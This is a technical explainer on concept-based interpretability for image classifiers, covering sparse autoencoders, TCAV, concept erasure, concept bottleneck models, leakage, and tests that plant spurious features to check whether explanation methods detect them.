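
ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared error is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The penalty term adds up the unit values, so it tends to grow when many units are active at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units but a worse reconstruction. Each unit's column of $W_d$ serves as its concept vector. Training usually keeps these columns at length 1, because shrinking $z$ and enlarging the columns could otherwise reduce the penalty without making fewer units active. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest unit values.

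This loss does not refer to human concepts, and in the common case where two concepts usually occur together, it favours a single unit for the combination. Suppose "water" and "webbed feet" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1 in most pictures of waterbirds. With a separate unit for each, the values add up to 2. A single unit that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with a value of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, so the loss is lower. A combined unit is unhelpful on a dataset like Waterbirds, because an auditor needs to separate the water from the bird.

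### Who names the result

A TCAV user names the concept before the analysis starts. ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders return only vectors and example images, so someone has to decide what the examples have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues named the groups they found and called the labels "our subjective interpretation".

Other people might have chosen different words. In one of their experiments, 30 participants described sets of pieces in a single word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". This disagreement matters little to someone who only wants to understand the network, but it matters more to someone who wants to correct it, because "ignore people" and "ignore faces" are different instructions.

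The boundaries of a discovered concept can also differ from those of a word. ACE found separate groups for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all of similar importance. A user who saw only the wavy group might call it "ocean" and overestimate how much of the ocean the concept covers.

A doubtful concept name is harder to question when it fits a plausible explanation. An image network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts that Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". The explanation seems plausible because people who clear snow often wear ski pants. But for the second concept, the factorisation supplied only a vector and some crops, which might also fit "bulky trousers" or "pale padded cloth". To choose between these names, someone would have to test pictures of ski pants that aren't bulky, or padded cloth that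 isn't clothing. A name chosen from the strongest examples may also fit the weaker ones badly, and these affect predictions too.

### Completeness

Finding several important concepts doesn't show that they account for the network's behaviour. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of how much a set of concepts leaves out. They reduce each image to its concept scores $v_c(x)$, which record how closely the activations of each part of the image match each concept vector. A small extra network $g$ learns to turn these scores back into activations, and the original network's remaining layers $h$ then make a prediction. If $f$ is the whole network and $a_r$ the accuracy of guessing, the completeness of the set is

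$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,] - a_r}{\Pr[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,] - a_r}$$

For a network that is right 90% of the time on two equally common classes, concepts that lead to 80% accuracy have a completeness of (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75. This measure is unrelated to the completeness in the impossibility theorems.

TCAV can show no effect for concepts that together have high completeness. For example, a network might output 1 only when exactly one of two concepts is present, as $f = a + b - 2ab$ does when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The images in class 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Increasing $a$ raises the output for the first and lowers it for the second, so the TCAV score for $a$ is 0.5, which the significance test treats as no effect. The same holds for $b$. But the two concepts together determine every output, so their completeness is 1.

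A low completeness score shows that something is missing from the list of concepts. Yeh and colleagues suggest that users respond by labelling more concepts, and they also developed a method to search for a complete set automatically. High scores are harder to interpret. The formula compares accuracy on the true labels, so a set could score 1 and still lead to different mistakes from the network's. The extra network can also use any information the concept scores carry. If there are as many independent vectors as activations, the concept scores determine the activations exactly (ignoring a threshold that sets low scores to zero), so even random vectors would be complete.

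There is also a problem with correlated concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that for a single yes-or-no concept $c$ and a two-class network $h$, both coded as −1 or +1, the part of the formula that depends on the concept reduces to

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \bigl|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\bigr| \Pr(c(x) = \ell)$$

This measures only how well the concept predicts the output. Suppose a network relies on water alone, and the presence of webbed feet matches the presence of water in 95% of pictures of each kind. Both conditional averages then have a magnitude of 0.9, and webbed feet score 0.95, although the network never uses them.

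### Erasing a concept

To find out which of two correlated concepts a network uses, one has to change one of them and leave the other alone. Pasting the bird onto another background does this in the picture. Concept erasure attempts it in the activations. In its simplest form, it subtracts the part of the activations $z$ that lies along the concept vector:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

With $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) again and $z$ = (3, 1), the dot product is 2.6 and $z'$ is (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to $v$. If the network outputs "waterbird" whenever the first activation is above 2, erasing this concept changes the prediction. The analyst thus observes the effect of removing the whole concept, not just the effect of a tiny step.

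But the vectors for "water" and "webbed feet" will rarely be perpendicular, and subtracting one then also removes some of the other. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, compare three ways to limit the damage:

- Their own method, orthogonal erasure, sets the match with the erased concept to zero and tries to leave the match with every other concept in a fixed vocabulary unchanged.
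- SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and then leaves out the erased one.
- LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest adjustment after which the activations have no covariance with the concept's label. No linear classifier can then detect the concept.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so the remaining layers may still recover the concept if they are nonlinear. A concept can also survive in directions that the erasure didn't change, as it did in the Waterbirds network that kept using water after a deletion.

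Erasure can also mislead in the opposite way, by changing the prediction for reasons unrelated to the concept. When Canizales and colleagues used SpLiCE to rewrite the activations of VGG19, an older image network, the prediction often changed even though they had erased nothing, because the rewriting had lost information the network needed. They dropped SpLiCE for that network. Any erasure experiment needs a control that rewrites the activations without erasing a concept. Even with this control, the edited activations may be unlike those that any real picture produces.

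### Minimal sufficient and necessary sets

Erasing one concept at a time can miss all the important ones. For example, a network might output "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both sea and a mast. If a picture contains all three, erasing any one of them leaves the output unchanged, so each would appear unimportant.

Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set. If the network keeps these concepts, erasing any or all of the others leaves the prediction unchanged, and no smaller part of the set is enough. In the ship example, {harbour} and {sea, mast} are both abductive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction, such as {harbour, sea} or {harbour, mast}. They call the concepts in a contrastive set necessary, although erasing only some of them doesn't change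 the prediction. Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, and one of their search methods uses this fact to find both kinds together.

The method needs no labelled images to compute the concept vectors. CLIP turns captions that mention a concept into a vector, and a linear map, fitted on training images, connects CLIP's activations to those of the network under study. This makes vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts practical, but the number of possible sets of concepts is then enormous. Even checking that one set is sufficient would mean trying every combination of the remaining concepts.

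To avoid this, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. A single run with everything outside the set erased is then enough to test the set. They report evidence for this assumption in their networks, but it fails when concepts favour different predictions. For example, a network might recognise a gull in a forest from its feet and beak together. With the beak and the forest both erased, the feet could still be enough for "waterbird", but restoring the forest could then change the output to "landbird".

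In tests of the method on everyday photographs and satellite images, ten or fewer sets covered every image in most of the cases tested, and sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets. But the explanations depend on how concepts are erased. For photographs that one network correctly classified as cars, the same search found on average about 1,602 contrastive sets per image with orthogonal erasure, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SpLiCE.

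Some of the concepts are also bizarre. For satellite images of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly, the five sets that covered the most images included {fairy} and {coal}. For lakes that it mistook for forest, they included {smoke, rat, duck}. The vector that CLIP derives from captions about fairies presumably overlaps with something else in the crop images. The causal test may correctly show that the prediction depends on this vector, but the vector's name is still misleading.

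### Joining concepts to image regions

A concept score doesn't show where in a picture the network detected the concept. Saliency methods can, because most of them can explain any number that a network computes, including how strongly a concept is present. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply them to their measure of a concept's presence and get a map of the pixels that lead the network to detect stripes. Fel and colleagues do something similar with the amounts in $U$. These maps show where a concept is, but a separate calculation is needed to find out whether it affected the prediction.

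Concept relevance propagation does both at once. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a pixel method that starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. In the basic version, a unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$ to the units $j$ above it receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

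The concept version stops at a chosen layer, keeps one unit's relevance, sets the others' to zero and continues downwards. Suppose a waterbird score of 10 splits at that layer into 6 for a unit that responds to water and 4 for one that responds to beaks. The ordinary map combines the two, while the concept version gives one map for water, totalling 6, and another for beaks, totalling 4. These maps add up to the ordinary map, so here the concept explanation is a more detailed version of the pixel explanation. It shares a weakness with ACE and CRAFT, because someone has to decide that the unit with a relevance of 6 stands for water.

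*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from concept names instead. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a segmentation model outlines these attributes in the images where it detects them. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and pass a threshold for overlap with the object, leaving 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each concept's vector is the average activation of 100 outlined regions minus the average of 100 regions that show other concepts.

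For a new image, ConEx makes a map of where each concept is present and multiplies it by a relevance map for the class, so a region stays bright only if it is bright in both. It then blanks out each concept's region and measures the drop in the class probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that concept's map gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The final saliency map is the weighted sum of the concept maps, and users can also view each concept separately.

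Elisha and colleagues normally compute the relevance map with layer-wise relevance propagation, but they also tried three other saliency methods. They scored the maps by revealing an image's pixels in order of importance (insertion, where a higher score is better) and by removing them in that order (deletion, where a lower score is better).

| Saliency method | Insertion, alone | Insertion, with concepts | Deletion, alone | Deletion, with concepts |
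|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

All three methods improved, although the strongest one gained little on insertion. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the concepts, because ConEx sets its weights by blanking out regions and measuring the class probability, much as the deletion test does. A version that weighted arbitrary segments in the same way would have been a useful comparison.

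The list of concepts is a bigger problem for finding faults. GPT-4o proposes attributes that describe the class, and the filter favours those that overlap with the object itself. For a Waterbirds network, this procedure would probably leave out "water" and explain the predictions by beaks and wings. If the network relies on the background, a faithful explanation has to include it, although Elisha and colleagues count the exclusion of spurious correlations as a strength. The method also accepts concepts chosen by people, as in one of their tests with predefined bird parts, so a user who already suspected that the network relied on water could add it to the list.

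## Networks built to predict through concepts

The designers of a concept bottleneck model decide before training which unit stands for which concept, and the network has to base its prediction on those units. Explaining the model through concepts therefore doesn't require searching the trained network for them, a search that may find the wrong ones.

### From input to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived a design that researchers had used in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but which ordinary deep networks had since overtaken in accuracy. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training loss that pulls each unit towards the recorded value of its concept. The first part of the network, $g$, turns a picture $x$ into concept values $\hat c = g(x)$, and the second part, the head $f$,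 turns those values into a prediction $\hat y = f(\hat c)$.

The head never receives the picture, so anything that affects the prediction must pass through the concept values. This guarantee is limited because the values can also carry unintended information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) measure how much in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

Every training picture needs a recorded value $c$ for each concept as well as its label $y$. With $L_C$ as the concept loss (added up over concepts) and $L_Y$ as the label loss, there are three ways to train the two parts:

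- Independent training fits them separately, and the head learns from the recorded concepts:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y)$$

- Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, but the head then learns from the predicted concepts, so it can adapt to their errors:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(\hat g(x)), y)$$

- Joint training fits both parts at once, so the label can also influence the concept values:

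$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \left[ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c) \right]$$

A large $\lambda$ makes accurate concepts the priority. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units merely have concept names.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on CUB, with its 112 attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray task is to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

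| Training | X-rays: typical error in grade (RMSE) | CUB: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck does not make predictions worse on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowers accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

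The bottleneck's concept units predicted CUB's recorded attributes more accurately than linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network's activations, with an error rate of about 3% compared with 9%. This accuracy does not show that the units respond to the named body parts, because networks can predict CUB's wing attributes from the bird's head.

Bottlenecks also relied less on backgrounds in one test. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so in training each attribute appeared on many backgrounds and no single background predicted it well. In the Waterbirds dataset, however, birds with webbed feet nearly all appear on water, so a unit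 trained to detect webbed feet could learn to detect water instead.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Replacing a predicted concept value with one supplied from outside is called an intervention. Suppose a bottleneck has two concepts and computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{webbed feet} + 1 \times \text{hooked bill} - 1.5$$

where a positive score means "waterbird". For a photograph in which grass half hides the feet, it predicts 0.2 for webbed feet and 0.8 for hooked bill. The score is 0.4 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the output is "landbird". Someone who can make out the webbing sets the first value to 1. The score becomes 2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, and the output changes to "waterbird".

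The correction applies only to this photograph. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next bird in long grass will need its own correction. Although the person expresses it in concepts, an intervention is closer to instance-level feedback than to an instruction such as "ignore the water", which is meant to change the model permanently.

Most experiments simulate the person with an oracle, a program that always supplies the dataset's recorded value. On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced concepts in a fixed order worked out on separate data. Two replacements cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any intervention but the best after the oracle replaced all ten concepts, presumably because its head had been trained on recorded values. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when the oracle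 corrected its concepts.

The recorded X-ray concepts came mostly from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could show this. Since radiologists derive the grade from these concepts, correcting a concept is also part of the grading.

### Corrections that contain the answer

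An intervention is a fair test of correction through concepts only if someone could supply the concept's value without knowing the species label. CUB's usual concept labels fail this condition because they are the same for every photograph of a species, so the values an oracle supplies depend only on the species. When Parisini and colleagues trained a head on these recorded values, it identified the species every time, so an oracle that fills in all of them in effect supplies the species.

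The per-photograph answers that CUB's workers originally gave are much less informative. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues used them for 25 of the species in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), and their bottleneck reached only 70.6% accuracy with every attribute corrected. Koh and colleagues, who replaced only attributes visible in the photograph, acknowledge that their CUB interventions are optimistic.

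A larger test has a similar problem. The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores the picture and each class name on every concept, then chooses the class whose scores best match the picture's. For each test picture, Shi and colleagues added a fixed amount to the score of every concept recorded as present.

| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 81.74% | 76.46% |
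| Accuracy after | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Wrong predictions corrected | 41.08% | 60.67% |
| Correct predictions spoiled | 2.67% | 9.92% |

The last row is useful because most reports give only the net gain. On CUB, the corrections spoiled about one correct prediction for every two errors they fixed. The gains also depended on keeping the increase small, since one four times as large left accuracy below its starting point on both datasets. Replacing all the values with the recorded zeros and ones, as an ordinary intervention on every concept does, cut accuracy to 49.4% on ImageNet and 58.6% on CUB.

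Shi and colleagues used an object detector to record which concepts were present. For each training picture, they had it look only for concepts that a language model had listed for the picture's true class, and they appear to have done the same for the test pictures. A concept that belongs only to other classes could then never count as present, so the records reveal information about the true class. A separate check on ImageNet shows how much this information can raise accuracy. When they deleted every concept outside the true class's list and corrected nothing else, accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as with the corrections.

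They also shuffled the recorded concepts as a control, and the gain disappeared. This shows that the gain depends on which concepts the correction raises. But shuffling breaks the concepts' link to the true class as well as to the picture's content, so the control doesn't show which link produced the gain.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that reveals the correct class more directly. A frozen vision-language model describes the picture in words, a filter removes class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the description. To intervene, the researchers added the top-ranked phrase for the picture's true class to the description. On the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, accuracy rose by 12.2 points for flowers, 13.0 for everyday objects and 13.8 for CUB.

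The ranking puts a phrase at the top for a class if deleting it from descriptions of that class lowers the class score a lot, so adding the phrase to another description will tend to raise the score. The procedure adds "webbed feet" to every waterbird's description, even if the feet are under water, and a meaningless code word would work just as well if the classifier had learned to associate it with waterbirds. A person would have to know the class to choose the phrase, and could then type the class instead. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to the phrases, but not that a person who can see the bird and doesn't know the species could correct the model.

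### Cheaper labels and higher accuracy

A dataset with 100 concepts needs 100 extra labels per picture. Few such datasets exist, and 72 of the 123 papers on bottlenecks that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed used the same one, CUB. Two variants of the model reduce the labelling, and a third is meant to recover the lost accuracy.

A post-hoc bottleneck starts from a network that someone has already trained. It keeps the network's activations $\phi(x)$, multiplies them by a matrix $W_C$ whose rows are concept vectors (TCAV's would do), and trains only a linear head $W_F$ on the results:

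$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \, [\,W_F W_C\, \phi(x)\,]_k$$

People then need to label only a small probe dataset, enough to find the vectors.

Label-free bottlenecks use no human concept labels. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP scores how well each one matches each picture. Shi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which prompts the language model for the most important features for recognising a class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter then drops concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name, or nearly the same as another concept.

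The question about surroundings helps users find faults. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the sample answers in the prompt include a pond, a net and a rod. For waterbirds, the list would almost certainly include water, so a user could see that concept's weight in the prediction. The lists are unstable, though. Shi and colleagues generated five lists for the same 100 classes, and on average two lists shared only about half their concepts, even when near-synonyms counted as matches.

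Concepts that are easy to obtain also come in large numbers, which weakens the bottleneck. As with completeness scores, random vectors can serve as the concepts if there are enough of them, and Shi and colleagues note that the head can then reproduce the original classifier. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that such a model uses the concepts as named. One remedy is to limit each prediction to about five concepts. With that limit, a label-free bottleneck classified 31.4% of CUB photographs correctly in Shi and colleagues' comparison. Cagliyan and colleagues list 58.6% for the same method without the limit, although the underlying networks may differ.

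Concept embedding models, which appeared in 2022, address accuracy. They give each concept two vectors, $\hat c^+$ for "present" and $\hat c^-$ for "absent", and compute both from the picture. The head receives a mixture, weighted by the predicted probability $\hat c$ that the concept is present:

$$\hat c^w = \hat c\,\hat c^+ + (1-\hat c)\,\hat c^-$$

With vectors (2, 1) and (0, −1) and a probability of 0.2, the head receives (0.4, −0.6). An intervention sets the probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. Training makes such replacements at random, so the head adapts to them.

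Concept embedding models often match ordinary networks in accuracy, but the concepts seem to contribute little to that accuracy. The training loss compares each concept's predicted probability with the recorded concept, but the vectors can still encode anything else about the picture that helps predict the label. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of CUB's concepts leaves the accuracy of a concept embedding model essentially unchanged.

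### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept values carry information about the label that isn't part of the concepts' meaning. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. If the biopsy image contains any sign of spread, the model can learn to encode that information in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also erases this information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

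A bird example shows how well leakage can hide. Suppose a bottleneck's only concept is "hooked bill", and half the waterbirds and half the landbirds have one. The concept is useless for telling them apart, but joint training might settle on these values:

| Bird | Hooked bill | Recorded value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| Landbird | Yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| Waterbird | No | 0 | 0.4 |
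| Landbird | No | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct. A nonlinear head can also get every label right by mapping 0.9 and 0.4 to "waterbird" and 0.6 and 0.1 to "landbird". The extra information might come from the water in the background. If an oracle replaces the predictions with the recorded 1s and 0s, that information is lost and the head can do no better than chance.

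Parisini and colleagues measure this with mutual information, $I$, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ compares what the predicted and recorded values reveal about the label, as a share of the label's total uncertainty $H(y)$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

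In the bird example, the predicted value determines the label and the recorded value reveals nothing about it, so the score is 1, its maximum. The interconcept leakage score asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the recorded ones do. With $J(u, v) = I(u, v) / \sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}$ as the mutual information of two quantities, scaled by their uncertainties, the score is the increase in $J$:

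$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ J(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - J(c_i, c_j)\bigr)$$

Each score is then averaged over the concepts or pairs of concepts.

Leakage can occur even when ordinary accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on pictures of simple 3D shapes, giving concept accuracy ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced all the concepts with their recorded values, the model with more weight on concept accuracy still predicted every label correctly, while the other model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores were higher for the model whose accuracy fell.

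They then trained many bottlenecks in eight settings and compared the leakage scores with the accuracy each model lost when an oracle replaced all its concepts. The correlation for concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 (on photographs of skin lesions) to 0.84 and was statistically significant in every setting. For interconcept leakage, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and wasn't significant in three of the eight. The models differed in how much weight training gave to the concepts. That weight probably affects both leakage and the response to interventions, so it may explain part of the correlation. A correlation of 0.49 also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models.

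A unit can have a low concepts-task leakage score without detecting what its name suggests. Suppose every waterbird has webbed feet and no landbird does, but a "webbed feet" unit has learned to detect water. Water predicts the label slightly less well than webbed feet would, so the unit carries less information about the label than the recorded concept does, and its leakage is 0. The score measures only information beyond what the recorded concept carries, so it would miss this fault, which Waterbirds was designed to produce.

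Most remedies follow from the causes that Parisini and colleagues identify:

- More weight on concept accuracy reduces leakage, but never to zero in their joint models. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, the models often failed to learn the task properly.
- Values between 0 and 1 leave room for extra information, and unbounded scores leave more. Independent training with strict yes-or-no values prevents leakage by design, usually at some cost in accuracy. In a milder version, Koh and colleagues gave the head probabilities in place of unbounded scores. Interventions worked better, and the share of CUB species the model got wrong rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.
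- Missing concepts encourage training to hide their information in the others. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, so a fuller list should help.
- A linear head can't represent every rule that connects concepts to labels, and the concept values then become distorted to make up for it. This happened in seven of nine comparisons. A more flexible head avoids the distortion but is harder to read.

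Other designs carry the extra information separately. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes models with additional unnamed units and models with a side channel from the picture straight to the label. The named concepts then don't have to carry the extra information, but Koh and colleagues object that the side channel may carry information about the same concept that a person is trying to correct. Cagliyan and colleagues call their caption model leakage-free because its classifier receives only text. People can inspect that text, but if the captioning model recognises the species, this could still affect which adjectives it uses.

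Concept embedding models have a form of leakage that makes interventions look more effective than they are. During training, a random replacement always selects the vector that matches the recorded concept. Training can therefore reduce the loss by putting more information about the label into the matching vector than into the other. When an oracle later corrects a concept, the head receives that information along with the concept. Parisini and colleagues found this leakage on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. For these models, a large gain from oracle interventions is weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

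### When interventions help

Researchers can rarely tell why an intervention failed on a real dataset, because nobody knows the true rule or the complete list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built tasks in which they control both. In one, a model sorts small pictures of robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents, according to body parts such as antennae, knees and the shape of the feet. An ordinary network classifies 88% of the pictures correctly. The researchers trained bottlenecks on five sets of concepts and corrected the concepts most likely to change the prediction, using either recorded values or a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time.

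| Source of the concepts | No correction | All corrected, recorded values | All corrected, 80% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| What annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

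With concepts from the true rule, interventions make the bottleneck more accurate than the ordinary network. In the second row it remains less accurate, because the sample contained only six of the ten kinds of feet. Some test robots therefore have feet that no concept describes. Even with every concept corrected, the bottleneck is right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Three more elaborate designs, including concept embeddings, could in principle have recovered the missing information from the picture, but none beat the ordinary network either.

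In the last three rows, giving the model true information lowers its accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues gave each model its own concept predictions back, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding didn't change which concepts the model predicted were present. The loss came from leakage, because the models had been relying on the exact size of each value, which any intervention overwrites.

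The benefit of corrections also depends on who makes them. When the simulated expert corrected at most one concept per robot, the bottleneck built on the true rule reached 88.6%, compared with 86.0% when the expert corrected every concept. An expert who is wrong a fifth of the time presumably spoils some values that were already right. A language model that inspected the robots was also about 80% accurate, but its corrections brought only 11% of the improvement that perfect answers would have brought, compared with 42% for the expert's. The difference was due to knees, which the bottleneck couldn't detect in its small pictures. The language model's answers about knees were also no better than guesses, while the expert's were right 80% of the time. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the results swapped as well. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore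 a poor guide to how useful the corrections will be. Experiments with simulated experts can't show whether real people are accurate on the concepts where a model fails.

The second task measures how much work a model saves people. The model checks completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and passes a board to a person when it isn't confident enough to keep its accuracy at 99%. At that accuracy, an ordinary network handled 2.6% of the boards alone, and a bottleneck handled 79.8%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, the bottleneck's share rose to 84.0%. Sudoku suits the method unusually well, since the concepts settle the answer completely and one broken rule makes a board invalid. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a similar result for checking forms, where every required section has to be present, but warn that the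 method may save less work on real data.

The comparison between human and automatic concepts was repeated on two real datasets. For photographs of skin lesions, correcting a bottleneck built on clinicians' concepts raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free bottleneck started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections per photograph, and ended at 68.8% when every concept was corrected. The contrast was larger on the 25 CUB species, although that result comes from a single training run. Before any corrections, the label-free model was 84.8% accurate, and the model trained on the workers' answers was 39.6% accurate. Setting every concept to its recorded value lowered the label-free model's accuracy to 44.5%.

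## Tests of concept explanations on models whose behaviour is known

Skirzyński and colleagues had written the rule that separates Glorps from Drents, so they could work out why their corrections failed. Researchers can test explanations of trained networks in a similar way, by building a fault into a network, confirming that it is there, and checking whether the explanation reveals it.

### Planting a fault

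In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training pictures of one class by adding a small text tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. A network trained on these pictures can recognise the class by the alteration alone.

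To confirm that a network had learned to do this, they took untagged pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and added the tag. The network's spurious score is the share of these pictures that it then moved to the tagged class. If 90 of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious. The normal networks used for comparison had to score below 0.1 for all three alterations and every class.

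Testing on both networks that use the tag and networks that ignore it can catch two errors. An explanation can miss the tag in a network that uses it, or wrongly highlight the tag in a network that ignores it. A test that includes only networks that use the tag can't catch the second error, so a method that highlighted every tag would look perfect.

The design provides much less evidence about faults nobody has thought of, because someone has to think of a fault to plant it. The planted faults are also unusually strong, and they give researchers a known answer to only one question about each network. If TCAV also gives a high score to "wrist", nobody knows whether that score is right.

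An audit without a planted fault can show even less. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered regions of retinal photographs, recorded how strongly two systems then detected concepts such as blood vessels, and fitted a separate model to predict the changes. This model accounted for 85% of the variation in the system it predicted better. The audit checks whether the detection of a concept responds to the right part of the picture, but it can't show whether a diagnosis depends on the concept.

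### Faults the user doesn't suspect

For saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the planted signal. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays that contained the signal:

| Saliency method | Tag, network uses it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network uses it |
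|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as clearly when the network ignores it as when the network uses it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). None of the methods revealed the blur.

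TCAV did better when the analyst knew what to test. With the tag or the stripes among its concepts, its scores revealed the spurious networks, and Adebayo and colleagues judge it less prone to false alarms than the maps. It failed on the blur even when blur was one of the concepts. To mimic an analyst who suspected nothing, the researchers also examined the scores for ordinary clinical concepts alone, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A statistical test found no difference between spurious and normal networks, as expected, since none of those scores concerned the planted signals.

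The corresponding result for saliency maps is harder to interpret. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But their scale counts anything below 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. The tag may not be the reason, because maps from two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ just as much.

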